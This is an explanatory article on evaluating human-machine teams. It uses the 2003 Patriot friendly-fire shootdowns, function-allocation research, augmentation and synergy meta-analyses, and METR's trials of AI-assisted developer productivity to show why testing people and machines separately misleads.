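# Measuring human-machine teams: situation awareness, trust, and the match between human intent and machine action

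## What a human-machine team is and why testing the parts is not enough

In a human-machine team, at least one person and at least one machine pursue the same goal, both act on the situation, and coordinate with each other. "Human-autonomy team" and "human-AI team" mean the same thing. Examples are a rescue worker with a search drone and a programmer with a software agent. Measuring such a team means finding out how well its members do the job together, what they know about the situation, how much the people rely on the machine, and whether it does what they meant it to do. The methods come from military testing, aviation, medicine, robotics and software work. These methods are needed because a machine and its operator (the person who works with, directs or supervises it) can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together.

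### Two aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. A Patriot battery is a ground unit that defends against missiles and aircraft. The official summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains how it happened.

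The Patriot's computer classified objects its radar tracked by flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The jet's IFF sent no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about one minute to decide, and fired. Their rules of engagement allowed it, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence.

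The software applied its criteria and the crew applied their rules, so on this track the software would have passed a test against its specification and the crew would have passed an examiner's checklist. The part that broke was on the Tornado. The British board listed other contributory factors. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left the crew without a wide picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed.

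A precaution added after the first shooting contributed to the second, of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

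Navies have the problem too. Two decades later, a US Navy ship shot down a friendly F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Tool or teammate

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), written for Pentagon testers, sets three conditions for counting a machine as a teammate. The machine must pursue the same goal as the person, act on the situation itself, and coordinate its actions with the person's. A tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction, and completes only the functions someone assigns it. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) uses much the same test: shared goals, divided responsibilities and continuing coordination.

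In an invented example, a rescue operator has a drone over a collapsed building. If the operator steers it with a joystick and watches the picture, the drone is a tool. Suppose instead that the drone's job is to find survivors. It picks its own search path, alerts the operator when it detects someone, and searches elsewhere when the operator rejects the alert. That drone meets all three conditions. Of the three, coordination is easy to overlook. Wojton and colleagues do not count a person and a machine as a team if each only searches a separate half of the area.

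The Patriot missile system is a borderline case that could be called either a bad teammate or an elaborate tool. It tracked and classified targets and could fire at them, but according to Hawley, operators had few opportunities to influence the engagement in automatic mode.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the word "teammate" for a machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather drop it and, as quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), speak of "powerful tool-like appliances" instead. He worries that the word leads users to expect too much of the machine and blurs who is responsible for what it does. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word. The committee pointed out that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that calling something a teammate does not make it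 the equal of a human or take the human out of command. It also conceded that the AI systems of the day fell well short of what an effective teammate must do.

Newer work has not settled whether AI systems should be called teammates. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military AI, holds that the people in charge of such systems should view them as teammates whether or not the systems really are agents. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, argues that "tool" ignores how much an agent starts on its own, while "teammate" makes the chain of accountability unclear. Experiments also differ in what they count as a team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 studies of human-AI teams and found that in the largest group, 18 studies, the AI mostly advises and a human decides. They calculate that 25 of the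 54 would be excluded if a team required an AI with unique capabilities that people perceive as a teammate.

Whatever we call a machine that gives recommendations, testers need to evaluate it together with the person who uses it. That person can follow a bad recommendation or reject a good one, and neither mistake can show up when the two are tested separately. Wojton and colleagues think that existing methods already do a good job of characterizing how people use tools, but this seems to overstate how well those methods work when the tool gives advice. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, describe the debate over what to call the machine as "quite sterile", and for the purposes of measurement they are mostly right.

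### The basic terms

*Situation awareness*, also called situational awareness, means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A person can reach one of these three levels without reaching the next. The drone's operator may notice an alert (perception), understand that the heat source lies beneath an unstable wall (understanding), and still fail to foresee that the wall will collapse before the rescue crew arrives (projection).

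*Trust* is a person's belief that they can depend on the machine when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the machine, the degree to which that belief is justified in given conditions. The drone's alerts might be excellent in clear air and poor in smoke. *Reliance* is the person's behaviour, whether they follow the machine's output, check it, override it or switch the machine off. Trust and reliance often occur together, but an operator who trusts the drone completely may still check every alert because the rules require it, and one who distrusts it may follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

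*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how well the machine performs in the current conditions. If a machine performs worse in smoke than in clear air, an operator who accepts its alerts as readily in both is badly calibrated, even if the overall acceptance rate looks right.

*Workload* means the demands of the tasks relative to the attention, time and effort a person has available. It can be low for most of a shift and then far too high. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when asking Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootings.

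The remaining terms describe how much control the person has over the machine's actions. A person who must approve each action is *in the loop*. One who supervises, and can step in while the machine carries on by default, is *on the loop*. The Patriot has a mode for each. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. A person is *out of the loop* when they cannot intervene after launch, as with a drone that searches beyond radio range and reports when it returns. These labels describe the intended arrangement, but Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

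### Why good parts can make a bad team

Wojton and colleagues say that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. The National Academies likewise hold that team performance is not an aggregate of individual performances. Taken literally, these claims are a little too strong, since a drone that cannot detect people in rubble will still be unable to detect them when it works with a human team. Component tests can show that a team will not work, but they are much worse at showing that it will.

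Testing the operator and the machine separately is not enough, partly because people work differently once the machine is there. Automation turned Patriot operators from controllers into monitors, and Hawley argues that humans are very poor at monitoring. Long stretches of correct operation make them complacent. They lose familiarity with the system and are slower to notice when something odd happens and to take over. Training also changes what operators can do. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed for situation awareness had atrophied because officers had spent twelve years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles. An operator's test scores from before such changes go out of date.

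A machine can change how its human teammates work together. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, people and a software agent controlled a remotely piloted aircraft as a team. The agent could exchange messages in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on targets. The people then adapted to the agent's way of behaving, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Testing each person alone could not have revealed this breakdown.

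Machines also create work for people, who have to watch the indicators, judge when the software is outside the conditions it can handle, and cope when it is. Machine-learning systems can perform poorly on data only slightly different from their training data, and the National Academies warn that people may then have to take on functions nobody planned for, including watching for deliberate attacks on the software. A test of the old job does not cover these new duties. The National Academies also cite an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons to do with the setting that researchers discovered only by going there.

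A team's error rate also depends on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a person and a machine screen the same X-rays, each misses one tumour in ten when working alone, and the team misses a tumour only if both do. If their misses are unrelated, the team misses one tumour in a hundred. If they miss the same tumours, the team misses one in ten, and the second reader adds nothing. If they never miss the same tumour, the team misses none. Their individual miss rates are the same in all three cases, so from those rates we can conclude only that the team misses between zero and ten per cent of tumours. Even that range assumes the person reads as carefully with the machine as alone.

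In the Tornado case, the crew and the software relied on nearly the same evidence. The software treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The crew, cut off from the wider air picture, had little to go on except the same missing reply and the symbol the software had put on their screen, so their check was hardly independent of the software's judgment.

### What a successful mission can hide

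Checking only whether the team did its job can also mislead. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces, and the board judged the missile defence "a substantial success". But by Hawley's count, two of the system's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

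Both numbers are right. The operating method suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries watching that traffic, there were millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. A test of ordinary size would probably have missed it. Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, and at that rate a trial of 100 flights would have no shootdown about 199 times in 200.

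Success can also make the weakness worse. During the 1991 Gulf War, there were anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode had come close to engaging friendly aircraft, but nothing came of them. According to Hawley, the Army left the war very pleased with the system. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. A record of outcomes leaves out the near misses, which were the useful data.

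A good result can also hide a weak member, because one side of a team can cover for the other. Wojton and colleagues note that either the human or the machine may underperform in a mission that succeeds, so they want testers to examine the team's capabilities and how its members interact, as well as the result. Suppose the rescue operator finds every survivor in a trial by ignoring the drone's alerts and searching the video alone. The mission has succeeded, but the testers haven't learned whether the alerts are any good or what will happen when there is too much video to watch.

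## Deciding what to measure: the team, its tasks and the claim under test

Testers who want to know more than whether a mission succeeded have many measures to choose from. In *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) reviewed 110 articles and found more than 150 measures, too many to use in one trial. Choosing among them is easier once testers have settled who belongs to the team, who sees the machine's output, how the team divides its work, and what claim the trial should test.

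Suppose the rescue service in the invented example wants to test its detector, the software that produces the drone's alerts. Twelve operators each judge 100 drone images. For each image, the detector displays advice on whether a survivor is visible, and the operator gives the final answer. The operators work separately, and each sees the advice only on their own screen.

### Who is in the team and who sees the machine's output

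This trial has 12 pairs of one person and one machine. The operators never work with each other, so there is no team of several people. Each pair is a team only in a loose sense, because the trial leaves out the drone's searching, and the detector by itself does not adjust to what the operator does. The pairs therefore fail the coordination condition that Wojton and colleagues set.

Hughes and Habli offer 12 questions for describing a team. Some concern its size, setting and goal, what each member does, and how they interact. Others concern its structure: whether members act in turn or at the same time, whether they could swap roles, who leads, how messages travel, whether everyone is in the same place, and how long the team lasts. In the drone trial, the detector and the operator act in turn and cannot swap roles, and the operator leads. Hughes and Habli call this type of team "AI Assistant"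 and found four others. In one of these, a person and an AI do the same job and share the lead, as when they play on the same side in the video game *Rocket League*. Hughes and Habli argue that a finding about shared leadership in such a pair is unlikely to apply to a team with one designated leader.

None of the 12 questions directly covers who can see the AI's output, and published studies often leave this out. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 86 papers and found that only 20 specified who could see the output. Another 45 made clear that an AI was visibly present but not who could see what it produced.

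The omission matters because an alert's effect depends on who sees it. If only the operator sees it, the trial measures how well one person uses advice. If a whole crew sees it, they can discuss it and correct each other, or all make the same mistake. If a supervisor can see who rejected which alert, operators may accept alerts they doubt to protect themselves.

### Who does the work, who decides and who answers for it

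*Function allocation* is the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machine. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* treats this division as a design decision that testers can evaluate like any other. It offers metrics for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Testers can calculate these metrics from a computer model or measure them in realistic simulations and real operations.

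The Fitts list, a traditional aid, compares what people do better with what machines do better, but it gives little information about who has to step in when something goes wrong. *Function Allocation* (2025) reports the first findings of a literature review that looks for methods offering designers more than a description of roles.

For the drone trial, a first attempt at the allocation might look like this:

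| Task | Who does it | Who may decide | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise whether an image shows a survivor | Detector | Operator, who may reject the advice | Operator |
| Give the final answer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Switch off a failing detector | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |

The table leaves out two pieces of work. The operator is responsible for missed survivors, so has to search the images in which the detector found nobody. The supervisor is responsible for detector failures but cannot see the detector's advice, so somebody has to report how well the detector is performing.

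This kind of work is easy to overlook because it comes from how the team divides its tasks. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, studied what happens when one agent has to carry out a task and another is accountable for the outcome. (They call having to carry out the task "authority", which corresponds to the "who does it" column above.) The accountable agent then needs information about the task, has to monitor the other agent, and may have to intervene.

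In one simulation, three aircraft approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. The researchers combined five ways of dividing the tasks between the flight crews and the controller with five ways of dividing the responsibility, which made 25 allocations. Whenever one agent performed an action that another was responsible for, the software added a monitoring action. As expected, moving tasks to the flight crews raised their task load and lowered the controller's. But once the simulation included monitoring, the total demand on each agent depended more on who was responsible than on who did the work. Dividing the tasks equally between air and ground also meant that the two sides needed more information from each other.

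The simulated crews and controller worked without delays or errors, and the software used a rule to add the monitoring work. Designers can therefore use the result to see where extra work will arise, but not how well people would cope with it. The result also suggests that assigning the detector to find survivors may save the rescue service's operators little work if they are still accountable for anyone it misses.

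*Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* proposes that an allocation also include *decision points*, where an agent has a choice of action, and *responsibility points*, where an agent identifies the consequences of its decisions. Testers can also use these points to decide where to collect data. In the drone trial, an obvious decision point is when the operator disagrees with the detector.

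It helps to do this early, because changing a table takes much less work than changing a finished interface. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise gives avoiding costly rework as a reason to test teamwork and calibrated trust while a system is still in development.

### The claim under test

"The detector helps operators" is too vague to test. A testable claim names a comparison, an outcome, and the people and conditions it covers, so that some possible result would show it to be false. The rescue service could test three claims about single operators judging drone images:

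1. Operators with the detector's advice judge more images correctly than they do without it, and more than the detector does alone.
2. Operators follow the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.
3. Operators with the advice know as much about the scene, such as where the survivor is lying and what might collapse, as they do when they search without it.

The first claim can be true while the third is false. With the detector's help, operators might find more survivors but stop noticing unstable walls, because they look only at the part of the image that the advice is about.

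Official test rules also start from the tasks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests with typical users and realistic missions and conditions, requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must examine what the system, including the human, is supposed to do, how it is supposed to do it, and what might prevent it. They must also evaluate whether users can predict what the machine will do, even outside the conditions it was built for, and notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language-model agents that many people now work with.

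A claim must also be about the kind of team in the trial. Shi and colleagues selected their 86 papers from a list of 419 on human-AI teams and AI-supported collaboration. Judging mainly by titles and abstracts, they expected 74 to be core evidence, meaning that the paper reports direct evidence from an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. The other 12 looked borderline. After reading the full texts, they reclassified 36 of the 74 as not core and four of the 12 as core.

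Researchers use the word "team" for very different arrangements. Of 27 studies that paired one person with one AI, 14 described their outcomes with terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". Shi and colleagues compare two medical studies. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Both studies are useful, but only the second offers direct evidence about how clinicians coordinate with each other.

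The audit's counts aren't rates for the whole field, because its papers were deliberately chosen from areas where such confusion was likely to matter. Categorizing the papers also took judgment, and two of the coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only 9 of the 16 papers they could compare before the lead researcher settled the disagreements. The basic finding, that a title and abstract often misrepresent the kind of team a study contains, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

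Language models did not reliably identify a paper's status from its title, abstract and similar details. Four runs, two each with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all gave the same status for 53 papers, but 17 of those answers differed from the full-text verdict. The test was hard because abstracts were available for only 40 of the 86 papers.

A result about one person taking advice does not support a claim about a team of several people, because the larger team can succeed or fail in ways that one person cannot. If the first claim holds in the drone trial, the rescue service can say that the advice helps single operators judge images, but not yet that the detector will help a rescue crew. A trial in which everyone works alone cannot show whether the operator passes the finding on, whether the crew leader doubts it, or whether two people each assume that the other has checked the alert.

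### Choosing measures with a framework

Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, sort measures into a grid. *Capability* is what a team brings to the test, *interaction* is how it works during the test, and *performance* is what results. Each applies to the team as a whole, to the human and to the machine. The table lists some measures for each cell.

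| | Capability | Interaction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Compatible knowledge of the mission, clear roles, lines of command | Team situation awareness, team trust, stepping in on each other's actions, passing on workload | Task success, timeliness, efficiency |
| Human | Training, knowledge of the mission, experience with this machine | Situation awareness, trust, attention, workload | Quality of decisions, errors, reliance |
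| Machine | Sensors, software, programmed knowledge of the mission | Its picture of the situation, monitoring of threats, processing | Quality of decisions, errors, timeliness |

Testers can start with the cells that the claim is about, then add those that might explain the result. The first claim in the drone trial is about performance, so it needs accuracy figures for the operators, the detector and the two together. If the operators do no better with the advice than without it, those figures will not explain why. The operators may have distrusted the detector or been too busy to consider its advice (the interaction column), or nobody may have taught them when it tends to fail (the capability column). The testers would therefore want to measure trust and workload, and to check before the trial what each operator knows about the detector.

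The second claim is about reliance, which the framework lists under performance, whereas it lists trust under interaction. The third is about situation awareness, for which Wojton and colleagues advise testers to assess how the machine takes in and judges information as well as how the human does. If operators fail to notice an unstable wall, the testers should find out whether the wall was visible in the drone's image.

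The grid lists 25 measures for the team alone and does not rank them. Using them all would be burdensome. It would also be a mistake, because if each of 25 independent measures has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance that at least one will do so is about 72 per cent. Testers who choose their claim after seeing the data can nearly always find something to report.

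Wojton and colleagues cite research in which some intervention in a teammate's actions improved performance but too much hurt it. If testers count how often operators overrule the detector, they therefore cannot judge whether the count is good or bad until they know whether the detector was right.

It also matters when a capability is measured. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that the results of one round of teamwork become inputs to the next. An operator who has judged 50 images knows more about the detector than at the start, so a measurement taken only before the trial may be out of date by the end.

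### Combining behaviour, questionnaires and interviews

Testers can measure the human side of the grid by recording what people do, giving them questionnaires or interviewing them. Each method misses some information that another can provide.

Records of behaviour, such as answers, response times and whether an operator zooms in, can be collected without interrupting people and show what they did, but not why. Questionnaires ask everyone the same questions, so answers about workload or trust are easy to compare, provided a trust questionnaire makes clear whose trust in whom it measures. But people can report only what they noticed and remember, and some will not want to admit that they stopped checking. Hidalgo and colleagues note that one-off surveys need few resources, although a long series of them keeps participants away from the teamwork under study. Interviews can bring out reasons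 that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but they are slow to analyse, and a person may give a sensible reason for something they did out of habit.

Behaviour seems the most objective measure, but relying on it alone requires *reverse inference*, or reasoning backwards from a behaviour to a mental state that could have caused it. The behaviour can have other causes. An operator who accepts an alert without zooming in may trust the detector, but may also be tired or short of time.

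An invented example shows how weak such an inference can be. Suppose half of a large group of operators trust the detector, and 90 per cent of those who trust it accept an alert without zooming in. Suppose 60 per cent of those who distrust it do the same because they are in a hurry. Out of every 100 operators, 45 who trust the detector and 30 who distrust it will then accept without zooming in, so 60 per cent of those who accept this way trust it. The testers would have estimated 50 per cent before observing any behaviour, so they have learned very little. If only 10 per cent of the distrustful operators behaved this way, the figure would be 90 per cent and the inference would be fairly good. How much a behaviour reveals therefore depends on how often people in other states of mind do the same thing, which cannot be learned from the behavioural record.

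The Pentagon's manual calls for physiological assessments of operators, but these do not remove the difficulty, because a racing heart can come from fear, effort or climbing stairs.

A second method can help separate the explanations. Suppose the operators who accept alerts without zooming in say on a questionnaire that they distrust the detector, then tell an interviewer that they had no time to check. The problem is probably time pressure, and persuading the operators to trust the detector would not solve it. Testers should report the operators' actions, questionnaire answers and interview answers separately, because a single averaged "trust score" would hide the disagreement that revealed the problem.

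## Measuring whether the team does better than its members

The first claim in the drone trial is that operators with the detector's advice do better than both unaided operators and the detector alone. To check this, the testers need scores from three *arms*, or experimental conditions: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the team does better than the better of the person alone and the machine alone. If H is the person's score, M the machine's and T the team's, then:

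- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − (the larger of H and M)

Suppose that in the invented trial the operators judge 80 per cent of the images correctly on their own, the detector judges 85 per cent correctly, and the operators with its advice reach 83 per cent. Augmentation is 83 − 80 = 3 points. There is no synergy, because the operators with advice score 2 points below the detector alone (83 − 85 = −2). Only the first half of the claim is therefore true. Over 1,000 images, the advice would help the operators get 30 more right, but they would get another 20 right if they accepted every piece of advice. They fell short because they did not always rely on the detector at the right times, though separate measures are needed to show this.

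If the testers had left out the machine-alone arm, they would have reported a three-point improvement over the person alone and not learned that the detector does better by itself. Without the person-alone arm, they would have seen only that the team scored two points below the detector, and might have concluded that the advice was useless. The machine-alone arm is often the easiest of the three to run. Here it needs no participants, because the testers only have to run the detector on the same images.

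This trial left room for synergy, and the amount depends, as with the two X-ray readers, on whether the operators and the detector make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 3 per cent of the images (20 per cent of 15 per cent), and a team that always chose the correct answer when they disagreed would score 97 per cent. If the operators are wrong on every image that the detector gets wrong, the team can't score above 85 per cent by choosing between their answers.

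A team without synergy can still be worth having. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that augmentation is a suitable test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the rescue service never lets software declare a building empty, it cannot use the detector alone, even at 85 per cent, and the three points are a real gain. Where the machine could do the job alone, a team that scores below it needs some other justification.

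### Time, rare errors and consistency

One such justification is that the percentage of correct answers leaves out something important. Suppose the three arms produce these averages for every 100 images, again invented:

| | Correct | Missed survivors | False alarms | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 80 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Detector alone | 85 | 9 | 6 | Under 1 |
| Operators with advice | 83 | 7 | 10 | 20 |

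With the advice, the operators make fewer mistakes but miss more survivors. If the service counts a missed survivor as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operators alone get 56 penalty points (4 × 10 + 16), the operators with advice 80, and the detector 96. The operators alone now do best, even though they make the most mistakes. The detector does best only if a missed survivor counts for less than two false alarms, and the unaided operators do best if it counts for more than two.

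Time could change the conclusion again. An operator who needs 20 seconds per image instead of 30 gets through 180 images an hour instead of 120. If the drone sends more images than the crew can look at, survivors in the unopened images also count as missed.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend composite scores that include the expected harm from each kind of error, because in fields such as radiology a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. They add that keeping people involved may make sense even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if the people catch some of those rare mistakes. A composite score is useful for making a decision, but its weights are a matter of judgment. Testers should therefore publish the separate counts too, so that readers who would have chosen different weights can see the trade-off.

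Averages also don't show how much results vary. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) counts consistent and repeatable success as a sign of an effective team. An average of 83 could come from 12 operators who all score between 81 and 85, or from 11 who score 85 and one who scores 61. Each person under the rubble depends on a single operator, so the testers should report the worst results and the spread along with the mean.

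A measure can improve while the result it is meant to track does not, as happened at software companies that introduced AI coding agents. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they found that lines of code rose by 30 per cent on average after companies introduced the agents. But the time between a programmer submitting a change and the company adopting it rose by 49 per cent, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. The rate at which the companies completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. A manager who counted only code would have reported a large success, even though much of the work had moved from writing code to checking it.

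### What experiments show on average

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of the 106 experiments they found that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three arms. These experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To combine measures as different as accuracy and writing quality, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples.

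The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, as in the drone trial, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

The team did worse than its better member when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and slightly better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, too few to be sure that the gain was real, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two decisions.

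It mattered even more which member was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, the team beat both (0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, the team did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
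|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because bird photographs and hotel reviews differ in many ways besides how well people judge them. The team's score on the bird photographs can't simply be the average of the person's score and the AI's, because it was higher than both.

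These experiments used an earlier generation of AI. A newer meta-analysis still finds an overall loss, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss in the earlier one disappeared when it covered only studies from 2022–23, a hint that the problem was fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built the newer meta-analysis to update itself, with AI agents that find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. The October 2026 version drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member (−0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI above about 70 per cent of people without it.

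The two results rest on different amounts of evidence. The augmentation gain of 0.53 comes from 451 experiments, but only 54 of them tested the AI alone, so nearly nine in ten could not have detected a lack of synergy. Those 54 may also be unusual. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The augmentation figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

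The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. An auditing agent from a different company's model family agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 per cent of those made after reading the full text. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. A more serious limit today is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than current ones.

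Stronger models should make augmentation easier to achieve, because they have more to offer the person, but synergy harder, because they raise the score the team has to beat. The 2026 data fit the first prediction, since AI helped people more where it was stronger than they were. The more promising route to synergy is to divide the work so that each member does what it does best. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

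How a team organizes itself may matter as much as who is in it. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) compared an AI agent working alone on data-analysis problems with teams in which language models played the human members. The lone agent scored 0.71 out of 1. Adding one simulated colleague lowered the score to 0.69 or 0.68, depending on the colleague's speciality, and adding both colleagues lowered it to 0.63. The larger team did more work and exchanged more messages, but useful findings did not reach the final answer. The three-member team's score rose by 0.13 when its members first agreed who knew what and who had to approve which actions. Nobody has shown that real people would behave the same way, but the drop from 0.71 to 0.63 is a good reason to include the machine-alone arm even when the extra team members are experts.

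### Whether people can tell that AI helps them

Asking people how much AI helps them costs far less than running an experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how accurate people's estimates are.

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that task. Fixing the tasks beforehand meant that nobody could appear more productive by splitting one job into three or by writing longer code. Across 246 tasks, the researchers calculated the change in time as:

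change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers' tasks took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent. The developers did not notice the slowdown, even though they had reported their own times after each task.

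The slowdown applies to skilled people working on code they knew very well, in projects with strict standards, using the tools of early 2025. Fewer than half had used the trial's main AI code editor before. The plausible increase in completion time ranged widely, from 2 to 39 per cent. The trial had no machine-alone arm, so it could measure augmentation, which was negative, but not synergy.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, but the person-alone arm became harder to maintain. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For 47 new recruits the estimate was 4 per cent less (range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger.

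The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had given them less reason to accept by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

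When developers hold back tasks from a trial, the result can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial will show no time saved. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Anyone who measures augmentation will face this problem once people depend on the machine, because the trial requires some people to work without it.

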